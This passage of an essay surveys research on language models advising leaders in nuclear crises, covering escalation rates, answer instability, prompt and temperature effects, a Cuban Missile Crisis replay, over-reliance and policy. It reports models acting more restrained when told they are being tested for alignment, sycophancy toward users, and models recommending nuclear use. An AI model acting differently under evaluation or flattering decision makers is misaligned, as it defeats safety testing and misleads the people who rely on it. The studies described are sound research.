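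The answers were also unstable. A leader who asked the same question twice would often have received different advice.

| Model | All five answers the same | Some answers nuclear, others not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72 percent of prompts | 13 percent of prompts |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49 percent | 17 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 percent | 17 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 47 percent | 21 percent |
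| Qwen3 | 37 percent | 27 percent |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36 percent | 20 percent |
| GLM-4.7 | 31 percent | 34 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 percent | 42 percent |

Gemini gave the most consistent answers but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of cases, so a consistent model is not necessarily a cautious one. Human advisers waver too, as Bundy did in the first week of the crisis. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, so they cannot say whether experts would have been more consistent.

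The models' recommendations depended more on which country they advised than on how the scenario was worded. In otherwise identical scenarios, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be justified, because real countries have different nuclear doctrines. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. When the researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and a strategic nuclear strike was possible, the rate rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It did not change significantly for the other five models.

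The multiple-choice format leaves out much of what a good adviser does. The models could not choose to send a private message, make a conditional offer or ask for more information, yet the 1962 crisis ended through a private, conditional offer. On a sample of questions, the researchers added "None of the above" and let the models propose something else. On arms control, the models chose this option in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. The sample is small, but it suggests that fixed menus can make models look less willing to compromise than they are.

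Some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than when they reason in English, Jensen and colleagues report in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026). In their simulation, the model advises the only nuclear-armed side in a dispute over an imaginary resource called oranium. The researchers wrote nine rounds of rising tension in advance, and the model makes one choice in the tenth and last. The facts of the dispute are the same in both languages, so better information cannot explain the difference.

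### Changing the advice with a sentence

Since small changes matter so much, users might be able to make a model more cautious on purpose. Elbaum and Panter tested this in a simplified version of Rivera's game. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to escalate easily. They ran each version ten times and scored every action from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

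| Change to the model | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| A 50-word summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8 percent |
| An instruction to plan for goals while limiting unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28 percent |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38 percent |
| Temperature lowered to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48 percent |
| An instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57 percent |

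Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The instruction about de-escalation eliminated nuclear actions. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because anyone can apply these remedies for free.

These studies have usefully shown that a user can make a model escalate less. But their score does not record whether a country achieved its objectives, so a model that always gave way would do very well. The remedies also depend on the person using the model. Giving the model a summary of what scholars know about escalation hardly helped, while telling it to look for ways to de-escalate helped most. A general who wanted a case for bombing could probably push the same model towards escalation.

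Researchers can also change a model's answers without meaning to. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including recent systems such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to act as a leader and rate their willingness to start a full-scale war from 0 to 100. The prompts forecast the war's chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military casualties and economic cost, each as either high or low. Half the prompts began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

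That sentence lowered the average rating from about 21 to about 7. The rating fell for all 20 models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's fell from 27 to almost zero. The sentence also seemed to change the models' priorities. The chance of success had the largest effect on the rating for 17 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 models with it. This was mostly because success and domestic support counted for less, and it is uncertain whether the models gave more weight to civilians.

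Chupilkin says that the result does not prove deception, and the sentence is much blunter than anything a normal user would write. But the result makes safety tests less reliable when a model can recognise them as tests, because a government might approve a restrained adviser and then find it less restrained in use.

### Replaying October 1962

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *From Script to Stage*, simulated the Cuban crisis with a system they were building to design social experiments automatically. Their request to it was "I want to reproduce the Cuban Missile Crisis." GPT-4o wrote candidate scripts, GPT-5 mini reviewed them, and AI agents then played the United States and the Soviet Union through the thirteen days. The simulation ended in peace with tense relations, as the real crisis did.

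The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the agents' decisions with those of the real leaders. GPT-5 mini gave a similarity score of 72.5, and a program that compares the meaning of sentences gave 53.5. When the researchers made the Kennedy agent consistently hard-line, fighting broke out on 23 and 24 October and the crisis ended in a limited armed conflict. The scores fell only to 66.3 and 50.9, so they barely differ between a peaceful crisis and one in which the two countries fought.

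The peaceful ending of the main run is weak evidence too. A supervising agent watched for departures from the storyline and inserted events to bring the simulation back. The models' training data presumably also included a great deal about the 1962 crisis. We therefore can't infer from this run what a well-advised Kennedy would have done or how likely war was.

Changing the names does not fully solve this problem, because a model that has read about Kennedy could probably recognise him in Payne's President Alpha. Payne answers that his models kept their habits whichever side they played, and that copying the Cold War should have made them careful, but they escalated quickly. This is a fair reply to the charge that the models were repeating events, but it is less convincing if they were repeating the strategists, many of whom treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Payne himself offers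 the strategists' influence as one possible reason for his results.

A commentary in War on the Rocks suggests that nuclear strategists may now have a responsibility to write with AI readers in mind. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own game between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute and concluded that nobody yet knows what makes AI players escalate. Safety training may affect escalation. In Rivera's study, the one model that had not learned from human ratings of its answers escalated most, and Payne suspects that this training explains GPT-5.2's restraint when it had no deadline.

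To replay 1962 without hindsight, researchers would need a model trained on nothing written after that October, and none of these experiments used one.

### People who take the advice

A model that plays a leader makes the decision itself, while an adviser can only influence the person who decides. There seems to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which people manage a nuclear crisis with an AI adviser. In Wolfe's Arctic wargame, the AI played Russia, so the NATO attachés played against it rather than consulting it. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes the centre's first wargame with AI in every part, held that November to find out whether people and AI can work together in such games at all.

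The best recent evidence on over-reliance comes from a much simpler task. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identified a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The study tested for both automation bias (trusting a machine too much) and algorithm aversion (rejecting it too readily). The cadets were better at judging when to trust the algorithm than members of the public of similar age and education.

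This is mildly reassuring about young officers, but identifying a target has a right answer that can be checked, unlike deciding whether to bomb Cuba. The cadets were also volunteers from a course and had probably heard more about the limits of AI than most politicians have.

In earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people made more errors of over-reliance when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, so a better adviser may also be harder to question. Rejecting correct advice can be just as deadly. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their computer's correct reading that it was a civilian plane.

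An adviser can also fail by telling its principal what he wants to hear, which AI researchers call sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found it in every model it examined. All of them gave more arguments for a user's view than against it, and on average they agreed with users and flattered them. The study found no significant trend since 2024, so newer models do not seem to be less sycophantic. Even so, chatbots that the researchers had made more sycophantic did not polarise participants' choices.

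Researchers still disagree about how to measure sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five methods and found that existing research did not check how people perceive the flattery. A head of government may also be more exposed to sycophancy than a study participant, because his staff may already be agreeing with him. Generals assured Khrushchev that palm trees would hide the missiles, and a sycophantic AI would have reassured him too.

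### What governments say about AI and nuclear weapons

Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed governments, all except Israel and North Korea, as having promised that people will stay in charge. In November 2024 President Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping made a non-binding agreement that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or launching nuclear weapons. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, who led US Strategic Command, told the Senate that AI would "remain subordinate" to human authority and that his command would use it to "enable and accelerate decision-making".

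These promises mostly concern the decision to launch and do much less to limit advice. Shanahan (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that in 2022 the United States, Britain and France went further, promising human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a nuclear decision. The three countries' paper did not mention AI. The State Department then put similar words into a draft declaration on military AI, but the published version left them out.

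Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, sees no evidence that any state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. He worries more about the systems around them, such as intelligence sensors, target recognition and the language models that staff use to analyse a problem. An error there could reach a president in an ordinary briefing, as the Air Force's mistake about the mobility of the missiles did in 1962. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in the assessments behind nuclear options. This would take little effort, and a president would at least know which claims to question.

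AI is already speeding up conventional war. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that American commanders in the war against Iran used a system called Maven to get targeting information in minutes instead of hours or days. Faster information makes it harder for a president to justify six days of debate like Kennedy's, though it doesn't force a faster decision.

### What would count as better judgment?

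Most of these experiments record which action a model chooses, which is little evidence of whether its reasoning would help someone else. Payne's forecasts come closest to testing judgment, because each model had to predict its opponent's next action before choosing its own. In games without a deadline, the average error was 85 points for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini, on a ladder that runs up to 1,000 points.

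The models' forecasts failed when they mattered most. Just before GPT-5.2 made a drastic attack, its opponents predicted that it would keep holding back, as it often had. In one game, Gemini noted that its opponent's repeated false alarms might hide a real strike, but still predicted only a threat. American analysts made a similar mistake in September 1962, when they relied too heavily on the Soviet Union's past caution.

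This failure might do less harm if the AI were advising a president instead of making the decisions. Gemini wrote down the danger before ignoring it, and a president who read that sentence might have taken it more seriously than Gemini did. Claude once wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, then escalated sharply in the same turn. As an adviser, it would have passed that warning on to someone who could act on it.

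Whether people would act on such warnings is an open question that can be tested. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes 2023 crisis games whose players had at least ten years of national security experience. The researchers randomly varied what the players knew about a rival's use of AI. They could use the same design to give some players an AI adviser and others none, then have judges who don't know which players had one assess how well each group understood its opponent and which options it missed.
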